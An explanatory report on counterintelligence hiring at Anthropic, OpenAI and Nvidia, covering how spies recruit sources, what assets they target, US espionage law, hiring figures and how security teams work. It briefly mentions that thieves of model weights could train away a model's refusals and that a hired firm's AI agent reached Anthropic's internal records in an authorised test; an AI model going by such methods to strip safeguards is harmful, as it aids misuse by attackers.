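# Counterintelligence teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia and the espionage they are meant to stop

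## What is counterintelligence, and what do spies want from AI companies?

In November 2026 Reuters, Fortune, the Financial Times and The Next Web reported that American AI companies were hiring former intelligence officers to protect them from spies. The companies include Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop the AI systems Claude and ChatGPT, and Nvidia, which designs the chips that most such systems run on. Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work so far that year, up from nine in 2024, according to a Reuters count cited in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026).

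Counterintelligence is the work of detecting, misleading or stopping people who gather secrets for a foreign government or a rival. Government agencies have wide powers to do this. The FBI, for example, can get a warrant to listen to a suspect's calls, follow a foreign diplomat, or persuade a spy to change sides. A company can't do these things, but it can read the logs of its own computers, interview its staff, limit what each employee can access, and plant a marked document to see who opens it. It can also fire people, sue them, and report its suspicions to the FBI.

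Counterintelligence is easy to confuse with cybersecurity and ordinary corporate security. Cybersecurity protects networks, accounts and the machines that hold the data. Corporate security protects people and buildings, with guards, badges and travel advice. Counterintelligence investigators start with the adversary, and try to work out who wants a given secret and which person they would go through to get it. Suppose an engineer opens a document that her job entitles her to read, and later describes it over dinner to a friend who reports to a foreign ministry. No one has broken into a computer or a building. The engineer is an insider, meaning anyone with legitimate access to a company's premises, systems or people, and the other two departments exist largely to let insiders in. In practice the three jobs overlap, since counterintelligence investigators depend on computer logs and badge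 records that the other departments keep.

AI companies face spying from China, Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a news-agency summary of a New York Times investigation based on court records and more than 20 interviews. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his 2026 testimony to the House intelligence committee, Feith explained why these companies are exposed by comparing them with the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme that Soviet spies penetrated despite its isolation in the desert. Today's AI researchers travel, change jobs, publish papers and work with outside contractors and cloud providers. Feith was arguing for a larger federal role and had reason to emphasise the danger, but readers can check the openness he describes by looking at conference programmes.

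### How an intelligence service recruits a source

An intelligence service that wants a secret can break into a computer or find a person who already has access. Accounts of the second method usually divide it into five steps: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting and handling.

Spotting means finding people who have the access, or soon will. For an AI company, the officer can do much of this from a desk, because research papers list their authors and professional networking sites show who works on which team. Next the officer assesses the candidate, looking for something that might persuade the person to cooperate, such as debt, political conviction, a grievance about a promotion, vanity, loneliness, relatives within the foreign government's reach, or a secret the candidate wants to protect. The officer also judges how likely the candidate is to report the contact.

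Developing is normally the longest stage and can take months or years. The officer, or a go-between, builds a relationship that has an innocent explanation. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, said an approach rarely begins with a request for company secrets. It may start at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. The first requests are small, perhaps for a paid opinion on published research, and later ones go slightly beyond what is public. Each favour makes the next one easier to ask for and gives the target more to hide.

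The officer recruits the person by asking them to work in secret. Some sources are never asked directly, and others are asked by someone who claims to represent an investment fund or a consultancy, and never learn which government is paying. The officer then handles the source by setting tasks, arranging payment and safe ways to communicate, and keeping the source calm and willing.

A company can see almost nothing of the first two steps unless several employees mention the same odd message and someone connects their reports. Its first good chance to detect the recruitment comes during development, when all of O'Neill's warning signs appear: a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues, and encouragement to keep things secret. But these happen in the employee's private life, so the company learns of them only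 if the employee or a friend speaks up, and O'Neill added that by then an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. The second chance comes during handling, when the source has to collect what the officer wants. This may leave traces on the company's own systems, such as large downloads or access to files unrelated to the source's job, though a source who only talks leaves no such traces. The evidence is much better at this stage, but some of the secrets have probably already been passed on.

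Not every case follows this sequence. Some employees take material first and look for a buyer afterwards. An intelligence service can also send its own person to apply for a job instead of recruiting an existing employee. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that people "seeking employment under false identities" had targeted it and that it expected more of them (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

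### What is worth stealing

An AI company's assets differ in how a thief can steal them, what the thief needs to use them, and how quickly they become outdated.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. The owner cannot recover a stolen copy, and the thief can train it further to remove its refusals to help with, say, a cyberattack. But the weights of a leading model fill hundreds of gigabytes or more. They are too large to memorise, so a thief has to move them over a network or on a physical drive, and running them for many users takes a great deal of scarce hardware. The stolen copy also does not get the owner's updates, and a few months later the owner will have a better model. How well the companies guard their weights is in dispute. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers,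 Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report in which two unnamed people put both companies at or just below the third level of a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic objects that RAND had no access to its internal systems. A rival can get part of the same value without the weights through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.

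Training methods and research results are harder to guard because much of this knowledge fits on a page or in a researcher's head. It includes which data to use and in what proportions, what order to do things in, and which promising ideas failed. Knowing about the failures saves a thief from repeating expensive experiments. A thief who has the method, and the computers and skilled people to apply it, can build both the current model and the next one.

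Anthropic has treated evidence about the pace of its research as something competitors could use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR, an outside evaluator, could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they cover. Outsiders cannot test Anthropic's judgement, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several readings, so a rival might have learned less from it than the company feared.

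Some research results are valuable because they could expose other people's secrets. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, issued a joint statement with two other federal cyber offices. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and websites private. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or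 told the public whether the flaws weaken them or break them. The headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) goes well beyond anything the agency has announced.

A foreign service would have clear reasons to want this work. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports a separate NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once they have the means. A working attack would therefore expose years of stored traffic as well as future traffic. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that unnamed intelligence officials fear China could steal the research to advance its own code-breaking. It also reports that the companies had told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power.

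*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will not publish their methods. But people outside the companies also know something about them, including government officials and, as the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) understands it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, experts who have sworn secrecy. A company's counterintelligence team has no authority over most of these people. Secrecy also cannot stop someone else from finding the same weaknesses, as two laboratories already did independently, but it gives users time to move to newer standards that the flaws do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while a presidential order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035, so the secret could keep some of its value for years.

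Source code, the text of the programs that train and run the models, is compact and easy to copy. It can save a competitor a lot of engineering. But it changes constantly and depends on the owner's machines, so an outsider may need months, or help from someone who wrote it, to get it working. Hackers can also use it to find weak points through which to reach the weights.

At Nvidia, the main target is chip designs. A design is of little use to a thief without a factory that can make the chip, so Feith also counts TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, among the targets. China has a clear motive because the United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to it. Feith said the leading American AI chips are roughly five times as powerful as China's best, and cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei may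 produce only one or two per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. New generations of chips take years to develop, so stolen designs and manufacturing know-how can stay useful for longer than a stolen model.

Spies also want to know a company's plans and its dealings with government: release dates, large contracts, what it will ask of regulators and what officials have asked of it. This information lets a rival or a foreign ministry act early, though it doesn't help anyone build a model and often goes out of date within weeks. The cryptography affair involved this kind of information too. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause that line of work, and that the talks, which began in the summer, stayed secret for months. Executives, lawyers and lobbyists know such things more often than engineers do, so a chief executive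 with access to the president is worth approaching even if he never opens a design file. Ma reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang kept such access while US intelligence raised alarms about his affair with a suspected Chinese spy. China denies the espionage allegation.

### The two federal offences

The press tends to call all of this industrial espionage, meaning the covert or unlawful gathering of a company's secrets for commercial gain, with or without a government behind it. American law is more exact. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, both concerning trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The definition covers business and financial information as well as technical material, however it is stored. It can include a method that an engineer has memorised, but not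 her general skill and experience.

| | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, sending, buying or receiving a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| State of mind | Intending or knowing that the act will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or sponsors, or its agent | Intending to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intending or knowing that this will injure the owner |
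| Benefit | Of any kind, including military or political | Economic |
| Link to trade | None | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |

Both sections also cover attempts and conspiracies. Under section 1831, prosecutors need not prove that the foreign government asked for the secret or received it. They must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit that government, which is usually the hard part. An engineer who takes files to start a company or please a private employer abroad has plainly acted for someone's profit, but proving that he acted for a state requires evidence such as an application to a government talent programme or state money in the business. Prosecutors can charge both offences over the same documents, and in January 2026 a jury convicted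 the former Google engineer Leon Ding of both.

The "reasonable steps" requirement makes the work of a company's security staff relevant to any later trial. If the company let everyone read a document, or never told staff that it was confidential, the defence can argue that it was not a trade secret. Access limits, confidentiality agreements and exit interviews therefore help protect secrets and are also evidence that the company took such steps.

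The two offences cover the later steps of recruitment much better than the early ones. A dinner, a flattering message or a fee for commenting on published research breaks neither section, because nobody has handed over a secret and perhaps nobody has yet agreed to. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 951, makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General, and prosecutors can use it without proving that anyone took a trade secret. They still have to show that the person agreed to operate under that government's direction or control, and a company that has noticed only a suspicious friendship is unlikely to have evidence of that.

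## Whom have the three companies hired, and from which agencies?

Revelio Labs, a company that tracks who works where, counted 33 hires at Anthropic. Reuters published Revelio's figures on 12 November 2026, and two days later Ma repeated them along with the numbers for OpenAI and Nvidia.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November | 2026 compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 | 2.4 times |
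| OpenAI | no figure | 9 | 22 | 2.4 times |
| Nvidia | no figure | no figure | 16 | unknown |

The three companies had made 71 counterintelligence hires in 2026 with seven weeks of the year left. Anthropic and OpenAI had each hired about 2.4 times as many people as in all of 2025, and at the same pace would end the year with about 38 and 25 hires respectively. There is no earlier figure for Nvidia, so its 16 hires could be a sharp increase or normal for a year.

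Most of this hiring probably came before the scandals that the press now uses to explain it. Nvidia's chief executive admitted to his affair on the weekend of 7 and 8 November, days before Reuters published, so the company must have made nearly all of its 16 hires by then, though it may have known about the problem before the public did. The arrest of an OpenAI engineer over a listening device in a conference room came in October, when most of the year had passed.

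### What the figures leave out

The number of hires doesn't show how large a team is. Anthropic's three figures add up to 56, but some of those people may have left, and others may have joined before 2024. The figures also don't include total staff. A company that doubles its workforce will normally hire more security people too, so part of the increase may just reflect how fast the AI companies are growing.

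The figures also don't show which agencies, if any, the hires came from. Ma describes the 33 by their new jobs, as employees hired for counterintelligence functions. Some may have come from the FBI and others from a bank's fraud department.

The count also depends on what Revelio classes as counterintelligence, and neither Ma nor Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese business article that uses the same data, gives the definition. Services like Revelio work largely from online profiles and job advertisements, and job titles in this field are vague. For example, an OpenAI advertisement for an investigator to protect its hardware projects asks for at least eight years of investigative work and accepts any of half a dozen backgrounds, including counterintelligence, factory security and computer crime. Analysts might disagree about whether to count the person hired. The two articles also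 describe the numbers differently. Ma writes that Anthropic "hired 33 employees", while Huxiu writes of 33 cases of "anti-mole" recruitment, using a Chinese phrase that could also cover vacancies.

The growth is probably more reliable than the totals, because a counting rule that is too broad or too narrow will distort each year's count in roughly the same way. But that only holds if the companies name their jobs consistently. If a company renames a "corporate security" post "insider risk", the count could rise without any change in the work.

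### Pay, and the shortage of candidates

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, according to Revelio. At those rates, the 71 people hired in 2026 would cost the three companies between $14 million and $36 million a year in salaries, which is very little for businesses of this size. The ordinary federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, so an experienced government investigator can expect a rise even at the bottom of the companies' range.

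Two OpenAI job advertisements compared by Huxiu suggest that pay for investigators has risen. In early 2024 the company wanted an insider-risk investigator with at least three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. In 2026 it wanted a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offered $230,400 to $500,000 before shares and bonus. The newer job is more senior, so the gap overstates how much more OpenAI would now pay the same person. Huxiu reports that heads of security at the largest companies can earn $1 million to $4 million including shares.

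Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs the security firm Insite Risk Management, told Reuters that "demand outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience." As the head of a security firm, he has some interest in the market looking tight, but the claim is plausible. Huxiu points out that people mostly get a clearance, a background in counterintelligence and a close knowledge of state hacking groups by working for the government. A company can't train such people in a year, so if it needs them soon, it has to recruit from the agencies. Huxiu also reports Falkenberg as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic still cannot find people, which goes further than his quoted words. In Ma's article, he says that AI firms "have snapped up a lot of security talent", so they are evidently filling many of the posts.

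### Staff who run security

Of the three companies, only OpenAI has a named former agent in charge of security staff. Aristedes Mahairas became its global head of corporate security in August 2025, after nearly 24 years at the FBI, according to Constantin.

Mahairas, who has a law degree, was a New York City police officer before he joined the FBI in 1996. According to *Aristedes Mahairas*, a biography from AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, he was later the FBI's legal attaché in Athens, a supervisor on the Joint Terrorism Task Force, and a section chief in the counterterrorism division at headquarters. He was also chief of staff to the head of the National Security Branch, which then covered both counterterrorism and counterintelligence. In 2015 FBI director James Comey put him in charge of the Special Operations/Cyber Division in New York. Another biography, *About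 Aristedes Mahairas*, adds that he worked undercover in several operations early in his career.

Mahairas has worked more on terrorism and hacking than on catching spies, though the methods overlap. While he ran the New York division, he described the threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to Business Insider and called cyber attacks a "cheap and deniable means to a worrisome end." The dates suggest that he left the FBI in about 2020 and so joined OpenAI after about five years outside government.

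He was not the first former agent at OpenAI. The Org, an online directory of company staff whose entries are unverified, lists at least three others. *Patrick G* describes an agent who joined the FBI in 1988, moved to LinkedIn in 2011, later headed corporate security at Twitter for over seven years, and became OpenAI's vice-president of corporate security in 2023. According to *Daniel F*, a special agent who had led work on national security intelligence left the FBI in September 2022 and joined OpenAI's corporate security department in July 2023. *Mark J* lists a former FBI supervisor, who also came to OpenAI via Twitter, as director of corporate security, but gives no starting date.

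Huxiu reports that Revelio calls counterintelligence hiring at the leading AI companies a recent phenomenon. If the directory is right, OpenAI had former agents in its security department at least three years before the 2026 surge, and other technology companies had been hiring such people for more than a decade. The larger number of hires is new, and calling the work "counterintelligence" may be new too.

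OpenAI hired one of its senior security executives from a private company rather than an agency. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it had hired Dane Stuckey as chief information security officer, responsible for protecting its computer systems. Stuckey had headed security at Palantir, a data-analysis company with large government contracts.

The names of more recent recruits are not public. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. The newspaper attributes its account to a person familiar with each company's plans, which is thin sourcing. Constantin doesn't give the number of recruits, their ranks or any dates, and "hired from the CIA" could describe a veteran case officer or a junior analyst. The intelligence community consists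 of 18 organisations, including the NSA and parts of the FBI, so the phrase doesn't show which agency Anthropic's recruits came from.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic confirmed or denied the hires in the statements that Constantin reports. OpenAI said it protects its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", and Anthropic said it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The lack of names is not suspicious in itself, because some former CIA officers served under cover and a company gains little by telling foreign intelligence services who will be looking for their spies.

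Even less is publicly known about who does this work at Nvidia, the company at the centre of the best-known case, or where they learned it. Ma gives the figure of 16 but names nobody, and neither Huxiu nor Constantin names a former intelligence officer on Nvidia's security staff.

### Directors and advisers

The most famous people named in the coverage are directors or advisers, who do not run security teams, open investigations or read access logs. Directors question executives and vote on large decisions. Advisers have less power, since the company can ignore their advice.

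Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. He had led the Army's branch of US Cyber Command, the military organisation that defends networks and attacks those of adversaries. In 2018, President Trump picked him to head both Cyber Command as a whole and the NSA (Associated Press, 2024). He kept both jobs under President Biden and retired in February 2024. Few people know more about how states steal information over networks, so as a director he can press OpenAI's executives to spend more on security and can tell when their answers are weak, but other people have to carry out the security work.

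Anthropic's best-known recruits sit on its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council, which the company set up in August 2025 with eleven members. David Cohen was twice deputy director of the CIA. Before that he was the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, a job that involved tracing and blocking the money of terrorists and hostile governments. Dave Luber, a civil servant for 38 years, was director of cybersecurity at the NSA and executive director of Cyber Command. Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri, helped oversee the intelligence agencies as a member of the Senate intelligence committee but didn't work for one.

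According to the biographies in Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*, the other eight come mostly from elsewhere in national security. Christopher Fonzone was general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence. Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby each ran the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons, and Patrick Shanahan was acting Secretary of Defense. The remaining four are a second former senator, two former advisers to congressional leaders, and the head of a think tank. None of the eleven biographies mentions counterintelligence.

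Anthropic (2025) announced that the council would help identify "high-impact applications" of AI in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research, and would deepen the company's partnerships with government. The announcement did not mention protecting Anthropic from spies, though Luber could no doubt advise on that if asked. Ma puts Cohen and Luber in the same paragraph as the 33 hires, so a reader could easily take them for the leaders of the team, but nothing in the announcement supports that.

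### The revolving-door dispute

Critics see these appointments as a revolving door, in which people move between government and the companies that sell to it or that it regulates. They usually object that officials may favour a future employer while in office, or use their contacts to help that employer after they leave.

OpenAI announced on 2 November 2026 that it had hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Secretary of the Army two months earlier. His job is to advise OpenAI's partners in government and business on using AI for national security, so he is not part of the counterintelligence hiring. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, quotes Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, who sees a pattern of hiring senior officials to "strengthen their business in dealing with the government agencies". Lee also thinks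 the move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. At the Pentagon, Driscoll had pushed for buying commercial software instead of custom-built systems, a policy that helps OpenAI but equally helps every other seller of ready-made software.

Intelligence Online, a French publication that covers spy agencies, argues in *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) that AI companies whose market values may be about to fall see intelligence and Pentagon contracts as a way to survive, and are hiring former agency chiefs to win those contracts and reassure the administration. Dardari (2026), writing for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, adds in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that the industry wants lax regulation.

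In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* also interpreted Anthropic's council as a way to secure the company's position in a lucrative market. But according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE, Anthropic announced the council after reaching a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon. The council therefore can't have won that contract, though it could help with later ones.

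Some members of the council had other interests in government business when they joined. Intelligence Community News lists Shanahan as a director of Leidos, a large defence contractor, and Blunt as a director of the cyber company Nightwing. Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken were serving on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, so they were advising Congress on China policy while also advising an AI company with a stake in that policy. This overlap seems a more concrete problem than anything in the general complaint about former officials, although it appears openly in the biographies, and nothing there suggests that either man acted improperly.

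The companies answer that governments need help to use AI well. OpenAI said that Driscoll would work on responsible uses of AI that improve the security of the United States and its allies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of spreading "democratic AI". Anthropic described its council as bipartisan and said it would support industry standards that promote a "race to the top" in responsible national security work. Both companies say openly that they want to work more closely with the government, so they don't really contradict the critics. The disagreement is over whether that is a public service or a sales strategy, and it could easily be both.

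Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) warns of influence in the opposite direction, from the security world into the company. The socialist magazine's example is Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Fontaine sits on the advisory council and is one of four current trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which will eventually appoint a majority of the company's directors. The trusteeship gives him far more formal power than Cohen or Luber has. Anthropic says openly in its stock-market filing that it intends the trust to be independent and to include expertise in national security. Fontaine is a former foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain, and his published biography lists no post in an intelligence agency, so his role is better evidence of influence from the national security establishment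 than from the CIA or the NSA.

These criticisms apply much more to directors, advisers and people like Driscoll than to the investigators who presumably make up most of the 71. Someone who reviews suspicious downloads has little to do with selling software to the Pentagon. The concern about former agents in those jobs is instead how closely they will work with their old colleagues. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches but generally doesn't apply to a private employer acting on its own initiative, so a company can examine an employee's work computer without a warrant and pass what it finds to the FBI. A former agent will know whom to call, which is useful when an employee is working for a foreign service but could be very damaging to one who is wrongly suspected.

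## What do the counterintelligence teams do?

Most public information about these teams' daily work comes from the companies' job advertisements. These describe what a company wanted someone to do when it wrote them, but don't establish whether anyone took the job or did it well. Some of the advertisements cited below are copies on outside job boards. Evidence about the offices comes mainly from the Financial Times, whose reporters relied on unnamed sources.

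| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing up offices | Financial Times reports | General statement about access controls | Nothing public |
| Searching for hidden microphones | Job advertisements | Company policy from 2024 | Nothing public |
| Tracking hostile groups | Job advertisement | Job advertisement | Job advertisement, for networking products |
| Investigating staff | Job advertisements and a known case | Job advertisements | Job advertisement |
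| Passing cases to the FBI | Job advertisement and a prosecution | Job advertisement mentions sharing intelligence with government | Nothing public |

### Dividing up the offices

Compartmentation means dividing information and space so that people can access only what their work requires. Constantin relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's offices have "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and that private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different access rules. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* summarises an earlier Financial Times report, from July 2025, that "information tenting" limited who could see sensitive algorithms and who could discuss projects in shared spaces. A tent seems to be the group of people allowed to know about a project, and a tented space the place where they can talk about it. McKay also mentions fingerprint scanners and computers that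 never connect to the internet.

These measures block different routes to a company's secrets. A turnstile admits one person per badge, so a stranger can't slip in behind an employee, and it records who entered and when. A fingerprint scanner stops someone from using a borrowed badge. Separate meeting areas let staff receive a supplier or a job candidate without walking them past a whiteboard full of results. Hackers can't reach an offline computer over the internet, though a person sitting at it can still photograph the screen.

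Meta's arrangement is simpler. The Financial Times found that its Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. One closed building is easier to guard than many closed rooms, and the approval rule covers important people, whom guards and assistants often hesitate to stop. But restricting entry doesn't limit what the people inside can learn from one another, whereas OpenAI's tents, if they work as described, divide people who share a building.

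Compartmentation reduces the damage one person can do and gives investigators a shorter list of suspects after a leak. It does little to stop someone who is authorised to work on a secret project, or an executive who has access to most of them. People can also ignore the restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's allegation that an engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room that he had no authority to enter. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who think the case shows that AI companies need tighter limits on employees' access.

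Attackers can steal the notes staff write after a meeting without entering the building. Huxiu reports that Cathedral, a security firm taking part in Anthropic's programme for finding its security weaknesses, attacked the outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT. Cathedral's AI agent reached meeting notes, salaries and internal messages about the most advanced models in under 12 hours. Anthropic said the test reached a "limited" set of systems and no model weights or code.

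Restrictions also slow down research, which depends on people hearing about each other's results. The companies know this, and OpenAI's advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* to build monitoring systems asks for candidates who can "balance preventative controls with user friction".

### Searching for hidden microphones

Security staff call this work technical surveillance countermeasures. A search team can use a radio receiver to pick up a bug that is transmitting. It can also use an instrument that sends out a radio signal and detects the faint response of electronic parts, even in a device that is switched off. That instrument also responds to the television, phone and video equipment in a modern meeting room, so the team still has to look behind things and unscrew them.

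By October 2025, OpenAI was recruiting a *Corporate Security Senior Manager* to lead a global programme for this work, "including RF [radio frequency] monitoring systems and technical vulnerability assessments". The manager would protect executives' offices, homes and travel as well as the company's campuses, and needed at least five years of hands-on experience, preferably with government training. OpenAI also advertised for a physical security programme manager to lead the same work, so the company may not have settled who would run it.

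About a year after the first advertisement appeared, OpenAI staff found the recorder plugged into the back of a television. According to Bot Mutiny, the company determined that someone had installed it about two days earlier. *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the company asked its own AI models to identify the device.

A radio receiver can't detect a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it. The recorder's owner has to come back for it, though, and a camera may catch him. A search also shows only that a room was free of bugs that day. Someone can plant a device the next morning, and everybody in the meeting is probably carrying a phone with a microphone.

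NBC Miami reported in 2025 that the October 2024 version of Anthropic's public responsible scaling policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had said the company would begin sweeping its offices for hidden devices. Anthropic confirmed to reporters that it had since set up the executive risk council and in-house security team promised in the same policy. But the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists seven later versions, so the 2024 plan is only weak evidence of what the company does today.

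### Tracking hostile groups

Threat intelligence is the study of who is likely to attack a company and how they usually do it. Anthropic's *Security Engineer* advertisement calls the company "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for states and advanced criminals, and describes a small team that exists "to make sure we see them coming".

The work begins with information from commercial services, public sources, government and other companies. Suppose another AI company warns that a hacking group has set up a fake login page. Anthropic's engineer would examine the page, look for other web addresses that the same people registered, and search the company's records for any employee who had visited one. The engineer would then write a rule that raises an alert on any future visit. The advertisement lists all of these skills, along with "deep, demonstrable knowledge" of particular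 state or criminal groups. The advertised duties also include sharing information with peer companies and government partners.

OpenAI's threat intelligence team has a wider brief. It pursues adversaries who try to "compromise our systems or misuse our models", according to OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering*. Misuse includes things customers do with ChatGPT, which has little to do with protecting secrets, so the team's size is a poor guide to how many people are looking for spies.

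The same caution applies to Nvidia, which advertised for a threat intelligence analyst in its networking product security team. The analyst would look for groups trying to attack Nvidia's networking equipment, which connects the chips in large AI data centres. This work helps Nvidia's customers, but it would not reveal that an intelligence officer had befriended a chip designer.

Threat intelligence generally works well against groups that reuse their tools and web addresses, because defenders can use what one victim learned to protect others. It works badly against a new group, and worse against an intelligence officer who contacts an engineer on her private phone. Anthropic assigns part of that problem to its insider-risk investigators, who have to "monitor and triage external threats targeting employees" and will normally depend on the employee to report the contact.

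### Investigating employees and contractors

The Financial Times described "internal risk" roles at Anthropic, which are probably the jobs the company advertises as "insider risk". The advertisements are better evidence of the duties than the newspaper's unnamed source. The duties listed for Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* include running investigations from start to finish, analysing computer logs and conducting "sensitive interviews of employees or other involved parties". Candidates need at least five years' experience of investigative interviewing. Anthropic also expects them to use Claude to speed up the work.

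An earlier version of this Anthropic advertisement, stored by a job board by September 2025, described the team's purpose as protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. Applicants had to be able to examine phones and computers and build up the company's own ability to do so. The later version lists "our people" first among what the team protects, before data and infrastructure. Under that description, investigators are supposed to treat an employee as a possible victim of a foreign intelligence service as well as a possible thief.

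OpenAI's *Senior Global Security Investigator* (2026) describes the company's main post. The investigator handles "complex, multi-month cases across cyber, physical, and human domains" and gathers evidence from logs, devices, access records, public sources and "subject interviews". The investigator also looks for unreported threats and examines hardware and software suppliers. OpenAI's *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* describes a second post, which covers secret hardware projects. Because prototypes pass through factories, warehouses and delivery vans, this investigator also studies visitor logs, purchasing records and shipping data. OpenAI wrote that it was "seeking to build" this capability, which suggests it had little of it before.

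Nvidia investigates its staff. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Insider Threat Detection Engineer*, describes a team that protects source code, chip designs, AI models and research. The engineer writes the rules that raise alerts, for instance about "unusual data movement" or activity around the time an employee leaves, and then reconstructs what happened. The listed duties include producing findings that "distinguish facts from inferences", but not conducting interviews. Nvidia also wants someone who can avoid assumptions about a person's intent. A related advertisement, *Intellectual Property Security Engineer*, asks for experience of investigating suspicious activity and familiarity with chip-design software.

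All three companies name the same kinds of monitoring software. One kind gathers security records from across the company into one place, another checks for sensitive data leaving the company, and a third flags behaviour unusual for a particular person. An alert usually comes after the first loss, but it can help the team stop a second. Employees who know about the monitoring may also decide not to steal data.

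The best-known internal investigation at OpenAI shows how little evidence investigators may have. On 1 October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that, according to the company, they had broken its rules for handling such information. Huxiu, citing foreign press reports, writes that OpenAI's security team had opened the researchers' personal phones and found that they had chatted with an outside researcher on the messaging app Signal, using disappearing messages. Because the messages were gone, the investigators could establish that the conversations had taken place but apparently could not read them. All three researchers denied leaking anything, OpenAI said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, and nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right.

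### Passing a case to the FBI

Companies turn to the FBI for powers they lack, such as demanding someone's bank records. American law generally doesn't require a company to report the theft of its own secrets, so its executives and lawyers usually decide whether to.

OpenAI's advertisement for the senior investigator says the job involves working with "law enforcement when necessary" and asks for a security clearance, or at least "willingness and eligibility to obtain one". A clearance lets an investigator read classified information if an agency chooses to share it, which could include the name of someone the FBI is already watching. Anthropic's insider-risk advertisement lists the company's legal, personnel and computer security departments as partners and doesn't mention the police. Its lawyers probably handle referrals to law enforcement. Nvidia's advertisement mentions preserving evidence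 and "escalation" but doesn't specify to whom.

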